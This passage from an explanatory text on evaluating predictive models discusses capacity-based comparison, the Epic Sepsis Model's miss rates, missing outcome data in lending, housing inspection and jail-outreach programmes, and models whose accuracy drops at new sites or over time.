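| Patients with the outcome missed, per 1,000 | 61 | 51 |

The models' AUCs differ by only 0.018, but the death model found 72% of its cases, twice the share that the kidney model found. This is partly because the kidney model flagged fewer patients than the number who needed treatment. A hospital with enough machines for 95 patients per 1,000 should compare models by how many of the 95 highest-scoring patients need a machine.

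A sepsis warning system in US hospitals had a similar problem. Bellibatlu and colleagues cite a 2021 evaluation of the Epic Sepsis Model on 38,455 hospital stays, in which the model had an AUC of 0.63. It raised alerts for 18% of stays and missed 67% of sepsis cases, while random alerts at the same rate would have missed 82%. Epic revised the model in 2022 and 2023, so these figures describe the earlier version.

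### Outcomes that nobody records

Studies of real systems can measure a gap or a loss under an actual budget, but the records often lack the facts needed to judge the decision itself. The missing facts depend on the kind of decision.

| Decision | Known for people or properties selected | Known for the others | Missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loan | Whether they repaid | Nothing | Whether the others would have repaid |
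| Housing inspection | Whether there was a violation | Nothing until an inspection | Whether the others were dangerous |
| Outreach to prevent jail | Whether they returned despite outreach | Whether they returned without it | Whether outreach would have helped the others |

Outreach records are misleading if the programme works, even though the county knows who returned to jail in both groups. Someone whom the outreach kept out of jail looks like a false positive, so a model retrained on these records would learn to give low scores to the people the programme had helped. The Johnson County trial avoided this by measuring the model's accuracy in the control group. Obermeyer and colleagues had no control group, so they ran separate checks to rule out a large effect of the care programme on the health measures they used.

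Random selection can supply the missing data, as it can in lending. An inspector could visit a few buildings that the model rates as safe, and an outreach team could contact a few people with low scores, as the Johnson County team did. This uses up places that might have gone to people in greater need, and a small programme may need years to collect enough cases from each group.

Results from one site may not hold at another. The third-placed skin cancer model had the highest AUC on the contest images, but its AUC fell to 0.704 on the clinic images, below the baseline's 0.735. Bellibatlu and colleagues describe a model that predicts severe bleeding after childbirth. Its AUC fell to 0.60 on 87,662 deliveries elsewhere, then recovered to 0.75 after local refitting. Results can also stop holding over time. Rodolfa, Lamba and Ghani used the previous period's outcomes to assign places to each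 group, so a programme that copies their method has to recalculate the places as its population changes.
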